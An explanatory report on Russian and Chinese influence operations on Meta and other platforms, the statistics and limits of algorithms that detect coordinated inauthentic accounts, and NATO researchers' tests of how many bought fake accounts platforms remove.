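The change of targets in November 2024 is harder to explain. *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (DFRLab, 2024) reports that on 4 September the US Treasury sanctioned ten Russians and two organisations, including ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked body it accused of taking part in Doppelganger. At the same time, the Justice Department seized more than thirty of SDA's domains. Meta said in December that the operators had quickly replaced many of the domains exposed up to then. The end of the US election could explain why they stopped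 targeting Americans, but not why they also dropped Ukraine and Poland, or why they apparently did so only on Meta's apps.

### A month of silence, then smaller campaigns

In late January 2026 Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's apps suddenly stopped. It resumed in March with the same kind of ads, now aimed at Hungary, where an election was approaching. The ads accused the opposition Tisza party of shady deals with Brussels. Meta says it removed this activity before the vote, and that in late May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany but not Israel, previously one of their main targets.

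Meta gives no reason for the halt. An expired contract, a reorganisation or a technical failure would all look the same from outside. *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), by the domain-tracking company DomainTools, describes the operation's web infrastructure as running continuously from 2022 through 2026. That suggests the operation paused on Meta's apps but not across the whole campaign, although a website can stay online with nobody working on it.

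Alongside the image ads, the same organisations ran smaller campaigns with more varied methods. SDA used 21 assets to promote invented news brands, such as Pulse Media UA, to audiences in the EU and Ukraine. This campaign went back to redirects and location filters, which the main operation had abandoned on Meta's apps more than a year earlier. About 1,300 accounts followed its Pages.

ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, ran the other two. One supported the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026 and addressed Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. Its Pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400.

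The other campaign combined propaganda with opinion polling. In Moldova the operators invented a research institute, asked people leading questions and advertised the answers as statistics. In the United States they placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on news sites that publish for payment, while also surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Whoever designed this campaign wanted to know if it was changing opinions.

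Defensive pressure may have changed which campaigns SDA relied on, but it may not be why SDA ran more than one. Meta presents these campaigns as the result of years of such pressure on a single operation. However, Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found that SDA had almost certainly been running a separate video campaign, which it calls Operation Undercut, since at least December 2023, before the operators gave up links on Meta's apps.

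### What the Social Design Agency told its paymasters

SDA worked under the Russian Presidential Administration and had to show results. Its staff saved 480 screenshots from Facebook's advertising software, which document at least 15.2 million ad displays, 74,000 clicks to propaganda websites and $48,000 in spending between May and July 2022. The later image ads had no links, so SDA could not count clicks from them and lost one of its more meaningful measures.

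Other measures rewarded SDA for being noticed. According to minutes that Bouchaud and colleagues examined, in September 2023 a monitoring team began collecting mentions of Doppelganger in the foreign press for a report promoting the agency's work.

In an undated internal study, SDA staff tried to work out how many of the misinformation posts found by Facebook were SDA's own work. Meta had disclosed that Facebook identified more than 40 million such posts in European countries in the first half of 2023, but not how many came from SDA. The staff picked one of Meta's fact-checking partners in each of France, Italy, Germany and Spain, read everything it had published from January to September 2023, and calculated what share concerned SDA's material. They declared the campaign a success in France and Germany and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain.

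This method treats every debunking as proof of influence, but a fact-check is weak evidence of how many people believed a story. The fact-checker may have chosen the story because it was crude and easy to disprove.

Output also mattered. *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, cites a figure from the leak of 33.9 million social media comments in the first third of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. CEPA treats the number as a sign of how seriously the Kremlin takes such work. The figure counts comments written and doesn't show whether anyone read them.

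Pamment and Tsurtsumia also studied the files in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) and concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. They found that countermeasures had not worked as intended, and that SDA had used them to strengthen its own position. Thomas Rid, a disinformation scholar who wrote about the leak in *Foreign Affairs* ("The Lies Russia Tells Itself", 2024), told Lawfare about a similar problem. He called it a feedback loop in which believing in a huge threat helps to make it significant.

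In May 2024, before the leak, Meta warned that Doppelganger's operators might exploit their notoriety to justify their budgets. If SDA's income depended on volume and press coverage, ugly ads that Facebook soon deleted were not necessarily a failure for the agency, because it could still report each one as work done.

### The trade-off between hiding and being heard

Secondary Infektion, the Russian operation that planted forged documents on hundreds of sites, dealt with detection differently. Its operators typically created an account, posted one article and abandoned the account, sometimes within minutes. If the dam consultant used each of her forty accounts only once, an investigator who found one would learn little about the others. But an account with a single post has no friends or followers, so almost nobody would see the post.

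Secondary Infektion accepted that drawback, and most of its posts got no response. Its greatest success came from the trade documents that Jeremy Corbyn presented during the British election campaign. The account that posted them mattered little, because the documents were newsworthy whoever put them online.

Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network, instead reused its accounts heavily. When Graphika first exposed it in 2019, it concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. As the large platforms got better at blocking it, the operators increasingly posted on smaller sites and then shared the links on larger ones. By August 2023 Meta had found it on more than 50 platforms and forums, including a Nigerian discussion board and the travel site TripAdvisor. Meta thinks its automated removals probably caused the move. The order of events fits that explanation, but no leaked minutes confirm it, whereas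 leaked minutes partly confirm a similar explanation for Doppelganger.

In August 2023, Meta reported removing 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages belonging to Spamouflage, and linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The operators worked in groups in different parts of China and posted in bursts in the morning, afternoon and evening, with breaks for lunch and supper. Each group seems to have received its internet access and instructions from a central source. Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" experiences, which occasionally included a serial number.

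A typical account posted the same article five to ten times over several days. One article could therefore appear hundreds of times across different services, and many companies had to act to remove it for good. Meta doubts that the operators planned this resilience, since they may just have had a quota to fill. The repetition also helped investigators, because a headline such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19" is easy to search for on every platform at once.

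Very few real people paid attention to the network. About 560,000 accounts followed its Pages, but Meta believes the operators bought many of those Pages from spammers, along with fake followers in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. One Page switched abruptly from lingerie ads in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan. Graphika had already reported in February 2023 that Spamouflage was using AI-generated newsreaders in its videos, and Meta says researchers quickly exposed these early attempts.

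Spamouflage shows that giving up concealment doesn't automatically bring an audience. Its operators posted far more than Secondary Infektion's and were much easier to trace, yet they reached few people outside their own accounts, apart from the occasional influencer or politician who picked up a post.

Operators can avoid the trade-off by advertising, because they can immediately buy an audience for a new Page with no followers. In November 2023 a Doppelganger Page called Clever Finance Kingdom reached more than 4,130 Germans in a day with an ad that cost less than $100. The operators could lose the Page the next morning and do the same with another. A platform's review of ads is therefore particularly important against an operation that expects to lose its accounts.

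### Freelancers and firms

Operations also hid their origins by outsourcing. People associated with the Internet Research Agency worked from Ghana behind a fake local charity, so their accounts no longer led directly to Saint Petersburg. Facebook and Twitter removed that operation in March 2020. Russia has kept using the approach, and a section of Meta's 2025 report covers its use of authentic operators in sub-Saharan Africa.

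Commercial firms provide a similar service to clients who often remain unknown. In 2024 Meta removed a network linked to STOIC, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv. The network's fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens in North America. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, but only about 500 accounts followed the network's Pages. LT Media, a firm in Vietnam, spent around $1.2 million on ads for campaigns that mostly attacked Qatar, and its operation also placed a billboard in Times Square. Meta believes LT Media was working for customers but did not name them.

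Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin, changed its methods after Meta removed its Pages. Real users in Benin had run these Pages, which posed as French and discussed French politics. After the removal, the operators switched to fake and hijacked accounts and hid their location so that they appeared to be in France. Meta kept finding the new accounts. It describes the change in methods as a response to enforcement, which the sequence of events supports.

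The most successful recent example was a network run from France and Spain. It had only eight Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and six Instagram accounts, yet about 184,200 accounts followed its Pages. It targeted people in France and seven African countries, criticising Ukraine to French audiences and promoting military cooperation with Moscow to audiences in the Sahel. Meta linked the network to foreign freelancers, probably working for Russians who wanted to hide its origin.

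The freelancers spent about $21,400 on ads, roughly 12 cents for each Page follower. They attracted followers with patriotic but non-political ads, which helped them avoid Meta's rules on political advertising, and later put political posts into those followers' feeds for free. Meta doesn't say how many of the followers were real, but it says the ads were meant to build authentic audiences, whereas it has described the followers of several other networks as fake.

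Outsourcing also leaves traces, because a supplier that serves several campaigns can link them to one another. The France and Spain network ran some of the same ad images at the same time as other known Russian operations, and investigators found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had hired the same contractor.

### Whether removal displaces operations and makes them worse

Meta claimed in its August 2026 report that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Doppelganger, for example, has survived removals, domain seizures and sanctions by the EU, the United States and Britain. People can also continue this work after an organisation closes. The same report describes another Russian network whose operators included people previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, which closed in 2023.

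The evidence that removal pushed these operations onto other platforms is weaker. Doppelganger was already on Telegram and Twitter in 2022, so its later presence there shows only that it survived. Researchers would need to measure activity on other platforms before and after Meta's removals to demonstrate displacement. The famous cases also can't show how often removal ends an operation for good, because they are famous for coming back. Some operators may have quit after their first removal, and they would appear in Meta's list only once.

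The second claim is that constant pressure forces operators to adapt in ways that make their campaigns worse. Doppelganger's ads on Meta's apps did get worse in 2024. The campaign had once copied whole newspapers, but now it was writing "U. kr. ai. n. e" to get past automated checks. SDA's apparent interest in quantity could explain some of the carelessness, but not why the posts were easier to read on platforms with weaker enforcement.

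Worse ads can still reach many people. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated what Meta earned from the Doppelganger ads they could detect in France, Germany, Poland and Italy. They multiplied the ads' reach by $3.22 per thousand accounts, the average price in SDA's 2022 screenshots. Their figures work out at about $24,000 a month in late summer 2023, $26,000 in the last quarter of that year and $29,000 in the first quarter of 2024. Because the estimate uses a fixed price, the increase reflects either greater reach or better detection by the researchers. The last figure corresponds to roughly nine million accounts a month, counting each account once for every ad it received.

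The next figure would be the most informative because it covers the period when the links first disappeared, but it is ambiguous. Bouchaud and colleagues give $129,689 for April to July 2024, which would be a further rise to about $32,000 a month. However, their total for the whole period up to October equals the sum of the figures up to July. Either they detected no more ads after July, or the last figure covers seven months, in which case the monthly rate fell to under $19,000. The first reading would mean that reach kept growing for a while as the ads deteriorated, and the second would favour Meta.

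Meta also says it blocks most of these ads before anyone sees them or within hours. That may be true, but a few hours can be enough for an ad to reach thousands of people. In April 2024, two ads with cartoons that SDA's artists had drawn the day before reached 11,295 and 9,202 people in France.

The claim is even weaker for the operators' work as a whole. The August 2026 report says that pressure degrades the quality of campaigns, but it also describes Doppelganger's offshoots as more fluid in their targeting and more diverse in their material. Their invented polling institute and consistent video personas took more skill than a meme without a link. No outcome could count against the claim if a crude return is treated as degradation and a skilful one as evolution under pressure. The offshoots' small followings support Meta's claim, but the France and Spain network's 184,200 followers do not,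 unless most turn out to be fake.

A fair test would compare an operator's successive campaigns. The claim would be in doubt if later campaigns lasted longer before removal, reached more real people for the same money or left fewer traces for investigators to connect. Meta can't supply these figures for networks it has missed, but it could publish how long each returning network it catches lasted and how many real people saw it. It normally publishes follower counts and advertising totals, which don't measure either.

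## How well detection algorithms work on known operations

Platforms rarely publish the error rates of their own detection systems, so most public evidence comes from university researchers working with Twitter data. When Twitter removed state-backed operations, it released archives of everything their accounts had posted. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, counted more than 140 of these archives from 21 countries. A researcher can mix an archive with posts from ordinary users, run an algorithm on the mixture, and count how many of the operation's accounts it finds and how many ordinary users it wrongly flags. Scores in such tests range from nearly perfect to little better than guessing, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the tests.

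### From bot scores to groups

Much of the early research looked for *bots*, accounts run by software. The best-known tool, Indiana University's Botometer, examined one Twitter account at a time and scored how closely it resembled known bots. To find out how many bots had joined a debate, researchers could run every account through Botometer and count those that scored above a cut-off.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and could not find a single bot. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people. Someone reading public posts could miss some well-hidden automation, but hardly in hundreds of accounts.

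When operation accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false positives. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, and 10,000 of them belong to influence operations. A detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 9,900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only 9% of the flagged accounts belong to an operation. Catching every operation account would add only 100 correct flags. To make half the flags correct, the designers would have to cut the false-flag rate to about 0.01%.

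Automation was also a poor guide to deception. Facebook's security team reported in 2017 that people ran most false amplifiers by hand. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) compared bot scores with coordination in three sets of Twitter accounts. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores, but in two of the three sets most of them had low, human-like scores. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) found almost no relationship between Botometer's bot scores and coordination.

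Researchers therefore began to compare accounts with one another. Anyone might change a username, but when several accounts pass the same usernames around, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Likewise, each of the dam consultant's forty purchased accounts might look ordinary on its own.

### How to build a coordination network

A *coordination network* is a graph that links accounts whose actions are more similar than you would expect by chance. Pacheco and colleagues described a general method for building one, and most later studies use some version of it.

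The researcher starts by choosing a trace, such as the links, hashtags or reposts that accounts have in common, or their posting times. The choice depends on a guess about the operation. The consultant's accounts exist to promote Valley Daily, so shared links would be a sensible trace. The researcher also drops accounts with too little activity to compare, for example those with fewer than ten reposts.

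Some shared links mean much more than others. Thousands of unconnected people will share a broadcaster's election results, but very few will share a Valley Daily article about the dam. Researchers usually adjust for this with TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), a formula borrowed from text search. In its standard form, the weight of link *i* for account *a* is:

weight(a, i) = (number of times a shared i) × ln(N / Nᵢ)

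Here N is the number of accounts in the data and Nᵢ is the number that shared the link. Among a million accounts, a link that 100,000 of them shared has a weight of 2.3, and a link that only ten shared has a weight of 11.5.

Each account now has a list of weights, one for every link. The researcher compares two lists with *cosine similarity*:

similarity(a, b) = Σ weight(a, i) × weight(b, i) ÷ [√Σ weight(a, i)² × √Σ weight(b, i)²]

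The sums run over all the links. Accounts with no links in common score 0, and accounts that shared the same links in the same proportions score 1. If the fake nurse and the fake engineer each share one popular link and one rare link, their similarity is 0.96 when only the rare link is the same and 0.04 when only the popular link is the same.

The researcher then discards the weak ties. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1%. The remaining ties usually form separate clusters, and the researcher reads the posts in each cluster to work out what the accounts were doing. Forty accounts promoting the same articles would produce a cluster with up to 780 ties.

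### How much similarity chance produces

Keeping the strongest 1% of ties doesn't prove that any of them are meaningful, because every dataset has a strongest 1%. The researcher needs to know how similar unrelated accounts would be.

Suppose that 1,000 links are circulating and each account has a 2% chance of sharing any one of them, so that a typical account shares 20. Two unrelated accounts will both share a particular link with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Across 1,000 links they can expect 0.4 overlaps. The Poisson formula, which approximates the number of rare coincidences, gives the probability of exactly eight:

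P(8) = e^(−0.4) × 0.4⁸ ÷ 8! ≈ 0.00000001

The probability that two accounts share eight links by chance is about one in 100 million. If an investigator already suspected two particular accounts, eight shared links would be strong evidence against them. But a million accounts form about half a trillion pairs, and around 5,000 of those pairs would share eight links by chance. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of accounts searched. With a threshold of eight, the expected number of chance pairs among 1,000 accounts is only 0.005, but a search of a million accounts would need a threshold of at least twelve to bring the expected number down to about 0.01.

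These numbers depend heavily on assumptions about ordinary users. If every account shares exactly 20 links, instead of 20 on average, the probability of eight overlaps falls to about six in 10 billion, and the 5,000 chance pairs shrink to about 280. Real users fit neither assumption, because they react to the same news and are awake at the same hours, so they have far more in common than independent accounts would.

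*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) measured how much such assumptions matter, using 26 labelled operations and seven kinds of action, such as reposting a message or using a hashtag. For each pair of accounts that had acted on the same items, the study calculated whether the actions came closer together in time than a *null model*, a mathematical description of chance, would predict. It tried four null models. The crudest spreads actions evenly over the whole period, so accounts can look coordinated just because their users are awake at the same hours. Another preserves each account's daily rhythm, and another allows for how quickly each item spread among all users. Theory predicted that detection would be easy in 84% of the cases examined under the crudest model, but in only 36% under the model that allows for how quickly items spread.

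Their calculations also show why large searches are difficult. Each pair receives a score of −ln(p) − 1, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce timing at least as close. Unrelated pairs average zero. A standard fast method, which searches the whole table of scores for a block of high values, can find a group of k accounts among n only if the group's average score exceeds roughly:

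√n ÷ (k − 1)

To be detected, the consultant's forty accounts would need an average score of about 2.6 in a pool of 10,000 accounts and about 26 in a pool of a million. The real operations averaged 3.4 under the crudest null model and less under the others. So a forty-account operation with a typical signal should be detectable among 10,000 accounts but not among a million. Searching every possible group of forty would in principle lower the required average to about 1, even among a million accounts, but no computer could finish the search.

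The formula is approximate and assumes that an operation is one uniform group, which few are. Still, it suggests that a human lead is valuable partly because it narrows the set of accounts to search. An algorithm is much more likely to find an operation among the few thousand accounts that discuss the dam than among all accounts on Facebook.

A cluster can also be too dense for chance to explain and still have nothing to do with the operation. In all six cases where theory ruled out detection under the crudest null model, Iannucci and colleagues found a significantly dense group, but none of these groups matched the operation better than a random selection would have. Their members did act alike, but most were ordinary users.

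### Sincere movements coordinate too

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of hashtags. They reasoned that an operator could reword each message to avoid detection but would probably keep the hashtags, which put the messages in front of the chosen audience. On one day, the largest cluster contained 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent a tweet to President Trump on a user's behalf whenever gun violence killed someone. The algorithm correctly found coordination, but presumably among real people who supported stricter gun laws and had signed up for the app.

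Pacheco and colleagues also studied the 2019 Hong Kong protests. They linked accounts that posted the same or nearly the same images, and found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. They could not tell from the images which of the clusters, if any, were fake. In several of their cases they checked by hand whether the accounts had coordinated, but they had no list of known operations, so they could not count the accounts they had missed.

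Some traces of coordination are harder to explain innocently than others. In records of 1.9 million Twitter usernames, six accounts had passed seven names among themselves, including ProTrumpMvmt and AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts seemed to be soliciting political donations from both sides. Real campaigners often share a slogan, but they have little reason to share a username with their opponents. Searching for traces of this kind produces fewer false alarms, but it misses operations that don't leave them.

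The British election study gives the clearest picture of sincere coordination. Nizzoli and colleagues collected 11.3 million tweets from the month before the vote and focused on the 10,782 users who retweeted most. These users were 1% of the accounts but produced 44% of the retweets. The team raised the similarity threshold in small steps and tracked which communities remained, rather than dividing accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated.

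The large Labour community thinned out steadily, but a small group campaigning against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay, remained almost intact even when only the strongest 10% of ties were left. Accounts attacking Labour over antisemitism formed another tight cluster. People facing ruin from a tax bill have good reason to repeat one another's messages, and may do so more faithfully than a paid troll. The study did not test whether any of the accounts were fake, so it reports no accuracy score.

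Later researchers used the same data to look for signs of harm. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Da San Martino and Conti, 2021) measured how much propaganda each community used. These measurements can help an investigator decide where to look first, but sincere campaigners use propaganda too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the British accounts coordinated but not inauthentic, because the data cannot establish who was behind them.

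The same difficulty arose in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024), a study of the 2024 US election. The team collected posts from May and June 2024 by about 178,000 accounts on X, 15,500 Telegram channels and 6,100 Facebook Pages and groups. The Facebook posts came from CrowdTangle, a research tool that has since closed. The team linked accounts that shared the same web addresses, within and across platforms, and separately linked accounts on each platform that posted very similar text. They identified 764 coordinated accounts on X, 233 on Telegram and 25 on Facebook.

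All 16 Facebook accounts that Cinus and colleagues found through similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. A media company that posts the same item on 16 of its own Pages is coordinating, but it isn't hiding anything. The Telegram results are more suspicious, because about 1% of the channels posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated sites, and none of these channels had a visible connection to a media organisation. The researchers saw potential foreign interference, but sincere admirers of Russian media could produce the same pattern, and the study had no evidence of who ran the channels.

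The text method also selected accounts partly by rank, taking them from the most central 0.5% of the network. Such a rule will flag some accounts in almost any large dataset, whether or not an operation is present.

### Scores on labelled operations

Twitter's archives supply what these studies lacked, a list of accounts that the platform had already attributed to operations. Researchers normally report *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation, and *recall*, the share of the operation's accounts that the algorithm flags. They combine the two in an *F1 score*:

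F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A low value for either lowers the score. Another measure, *AUC*, is the probability that an algorithm ranks a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Luceri and colleagues used 49 million tweets from operations that Twitter had linked to six countries or pairs of countries. For comparison, they added ordinary users who had used the same hashtags at about the same time. They built five networks, each from a different trace, and found that no single trace worked for every operation. The table gives the share of each operation's accounts that appeared in each network.

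| Operations | Same reposts | Fast reposts | Same links | Same hashtag sequence | Similar text | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 12% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 94% | 71% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 11% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 22% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 59% | 34% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 61% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

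Ordinary users also appear in these networks, so appearing in one is not enough to identify an account as part of an operation. The usual next step is to discard weak ties, but this worked badly. With thresholds from earlier studies, the average AUC for each trace was between 0.47 and 0.61. Tuning the thresholds raised this to between 0.52 and 0.72, but it required knowing which accounts belonged to the operation, information that nobody has when looking for an undiscovered one.

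Luceri and colleagues did better by ranking accounts on *eigenvector centrality*, which is high for an account with ties to many other well-connected accounts. An account therefore ranks higher if it is moderately similar to many accounts than if it is very similar to only one. In the combined network, this ranking had an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. They then trained a model on labelled examples of where operation accounts sit in the network, and it had an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. When they put all the countries' operations into one network, precision was 0.95 and recall 0.70.

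These are good results, but operation accounts made up about 6% of the accounts in the data, compared with 0.01% in the earlier example of a platform with 100 million accounts. A precision of 0.95 here implies that the model flagged roughly one ordinary account in 450. At the same rates, it would correctly flag about 7,000 accounts on the larger platform and wrongly flag more than 200,000.

The comparison data may also have made the task too easy. The archives contain all of an operation account's tweets, but the researchers collected at most about 100 tweets from each ordinary user for each operation. The whole dataset averages roughly 5,100 tweets per operation account and 80 per ordinary user. An algorithm could therefore score well partly by detecting which accounts had more tweets. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in activity might have separated the two groups.

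Combining traces does not always improve detection. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) reports that a model combining four traces with their timing had the highest precision of the methods it compared. But Iannucci and colleagues recovered less of the operations by combining all seven kinds of action than from the single traces with strong signals. Different parts of an operation tended to do different things, and pairs of accounts could typically be compared on only one or two traces. A combined network therefore covers more of an operation but also includes many more bystanders.

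### What happens with an unfamiliar operation

Platforms mostly need to find operations that they haven't seen before. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this using ten operations from Twitter's archives and four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament, academic security researchers and a random set of users. The politicians made the test harder because they coordinate constantly and some of their staff schedule posts in advance.

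The team classified a whole group's activity over a day or a week, not single accounts. For each group they built six coordination networks, most of which linked accounts that had done the same thing within a minute of each other. They described each network with seven statistics, such as the number of ties and the size of the largest cluster, and trained a model on the resulting 42 numbers. In the easier test, the training data included earlier activity from the same operations. In the harder test, it included no activity from either the operation or the legitimate group being classified. The table gives the results for weekly activity.

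| Test | Operations as a share of all groups | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar operations | One in four | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Familiar operations | One in ten | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New operations | One in four | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| New operations | One in ten | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Making operations rarer in the test hardly affected the score for familiar ones, but it cut precision by more than half for new ones. The model recognised most of the new operations but also flagged many legitimate groups. Even at one group in ten, operations were far more common in the test than they are on a real platform.

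Some of these false alarms had an obvious cause. The model misclassified Congress as an influence operation around the State of the Union address in February 2019, when members reacted to the same speech at the same time. It did the same with the British Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. But seven of the ten days it most often got wrong had no such event, and coordination on those days was fairly low, so removing major public occasions from the data would not solve the problem.

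Operations also differ in ways that make past examples less useful. Accounts in one Saudi operation posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and mainly shared links and hashtags. A Turkish operation used a steady mix of methods. A model trained on one operation may have few useful signals for detecting the other.

Even on familiar data, recent scores are modest when a test includes many operations. The best earlier method that Iannucci and colleagues cite had a median F1 of 0.39 across their 26 operations. Their own method reached 0.62 using reposts alone and 0.40 across all seven kinds of action, even though they gave it the number of accounts to find.

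The detection method did best with the two crudest null models, which described ordinary users least accurately. Iannucci and colleagues suspect the benchmark caused this. Its ordinary users are accounts that used each operation's hashtags on the same dates, with at most 100 posts each on those dates, so their timing differs from that of the operation accounts for reasons unrelated to deception.

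The labels have a similar weakness, because Twitter's archives, like Meta's takedown reports, include only operations that the platform caught. Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts. If it looked for accounts posting in unison, an algorithm that does the same will score well on them. A high score shows that an algorithm can reproduce many of Twitter's decisions. The "ordinary" users may also include accounts that Twitter missed, and the test would count a correct flag on one of them as an error.

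### Judging an account by its own history

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, February 2026) returned to judging accounts one at a time, but without testing whether software ran them. It studied Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. Reddit had named 944 suspicious accounts, but most had no visible activity left and others had done very little, which left 99 to study. The paper compared these with ordinary Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018.

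They treated each account's history as a series of choices. At any moment a user is in one of 12 situations, such as having just started a discussion or received a reply that disagrees with them. The user then does one of six things, which include starting another discussion, replying to someone and waiting for a reply. In the simplest version of the method, the researchers count how often each choice follows each situation:

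P(action | situation) = times the user took that action in that situation ÷ times the user was in that situation

The resulting table of 72 probabilities describes how someone uses Reddit and includes nothing they wrote. A classifier then learns to distinguish the trolls' tables from those of other users.

The best version of the simple counting method scored 94.9% on an F1 measure that gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight, while a classifier that read the accounts' text scored 91.2%. The gap was much wider for new accounts. After three actions, the counting method scored 91.4% and the text method 74.2%. Many trolls began by starting several discussions in quick succession, whereas newcomers to Reddit more often begin by replying to others. The trolls rarely replied to anyone throughout their histories.

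The classifiers consistently missed three of the 99 accounts. These three mostly replied to other users, and their posts contained no clear sign of a Russian campaign. Reddit may have had technical indicators against them that outsiders cannot see, or it may have accused them wrongly.

The method doesn't need to find a troll's accomplices, so it could in principle catch an operator who uses a single account. It also avoids treating sincere activists as suspicious just because they act alike. But each test used 99 trolls and 99 ordinary users, whereas ordinary users far outnumber trolls on real platforms. If the errors fell evenly on both groups, about 5% of ordinary users would be wrongly flagged, or five million people on a platform of 100 million. Because all the trolls came from one organisation, the study also resembles the easier test by Vargas and colleagues, in which the model was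 trained on data from the same operation it had to detect.

Schneider and colleagues argue that behaviour will remain useful for detection as AI makes convincing text cheap to produce. Their comparison of behaviour with text supports this for the Internet Research Agency's staff. Those trolls had little time for conversation, which may explain their reluctance to reply better than deception does. An AI agent could reply to strangers all day at very little cost, and researchers have begun to study how such agents behave in simulations.

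## What fake accounts cost and how long they last

A researcher who buys fake likes knows that the accounts delivering them are fake, even if the platform never detects them. Unlike takedown reports and Twitter's archives, a purchase test can therefore show how much a platform misses, at least among cheap services.

### Buying likes and counting the survivors

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, has tested platforms by buying fake engagement since 2019. In the first test, reported in *Falling Behind*, Bay and Fredheim (2019) spent €300 with 11 Russian sellers and five from elsewhere in Europe. They received 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, mostly for harmless posts by their own fake accounts, and identified 18,739 accounts behind the purchases. They tracked how many of these accounts survived over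 several weeks, then reported 100 to each of four platforms. Three weeks later, the platforms had removed 18 of the 400.

The latest round ran from September to November 2025 and covered seven platforms and ten sellers. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from 30,011 accounts. It puts the cost at €252 but gives the same total for a separate test of ads, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Ten payments to the sellers came to about $230, which suggests the true cost was close to the reported one.

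| Platform | Accounts removed, 2019 (after six weeks) | Accounts removed, 2025 (after five weeks) | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2019 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2025 | Price of one account, 2025 (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (Twitter in 2019) | 35% | 82% | 40% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 11% | 55% | 57% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Facebook | 21% | 39% | 74% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 14% | 22% | 99% | 84% | 0.8 |
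| TikTok | – | 4% | – | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 7.2 |
| VKontakte | – | 96% | – | 70% | 71.5 |
| Bluesky | – | 55% | – | 100% | 11.6 |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, the highest rate so far. This is a plain average of seven widely varying percentages, but the four platforms in both rounds also improved, from an average of 20% to about 50%. Nearly all the gain is recent, since the average was still 13% in 2024.

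The platforms did less well at removing the engagement itself. On X, YouTube and Facebook, about as much of it survived in 2025 as in 2019. That comparison is rough because the mix of likes, views and followers changed between the rounds. All four platforms also did better in 2025 than in any round from 2020 to 2024. But people who buy likes want a higher count under the post, and deleting the fake accounts doesn't always lower that count. VKontakte, the Russian network, removed nearly every fake account but left most of their likes and comments in place.

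Sellers delivered about 76% of an order within 72 hours in 2025, down from about 96% in 2024. Bay and Fredheim interpret the slower delivery as a sign that sellers have to spread out their activity to avoid removal. Delaying fake activity can matter more than deleting it, because in 2019 the first removals usually came three to five days after purchase, by which time most posts have already reached their audience.

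Reporting fake accounts still achieves little. In 2025 Facebook did best, removing nearly a quarter of the reported accounts within five days, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already deleted most of the fakes, so the ones left to report were presumably the hardest to recognise. TikTok cleaned up only the posts that the researchers showed it.

Some prices have risen and others have fallen. In 2019, €10 bought about 4,000 likes on Instagram or 781 on YouTube, and at most about 13,000 views on any platform. By 2025, €10 bought 156,000 views on X, even though X had become the most expensive platform for a mixed basket of engagement.

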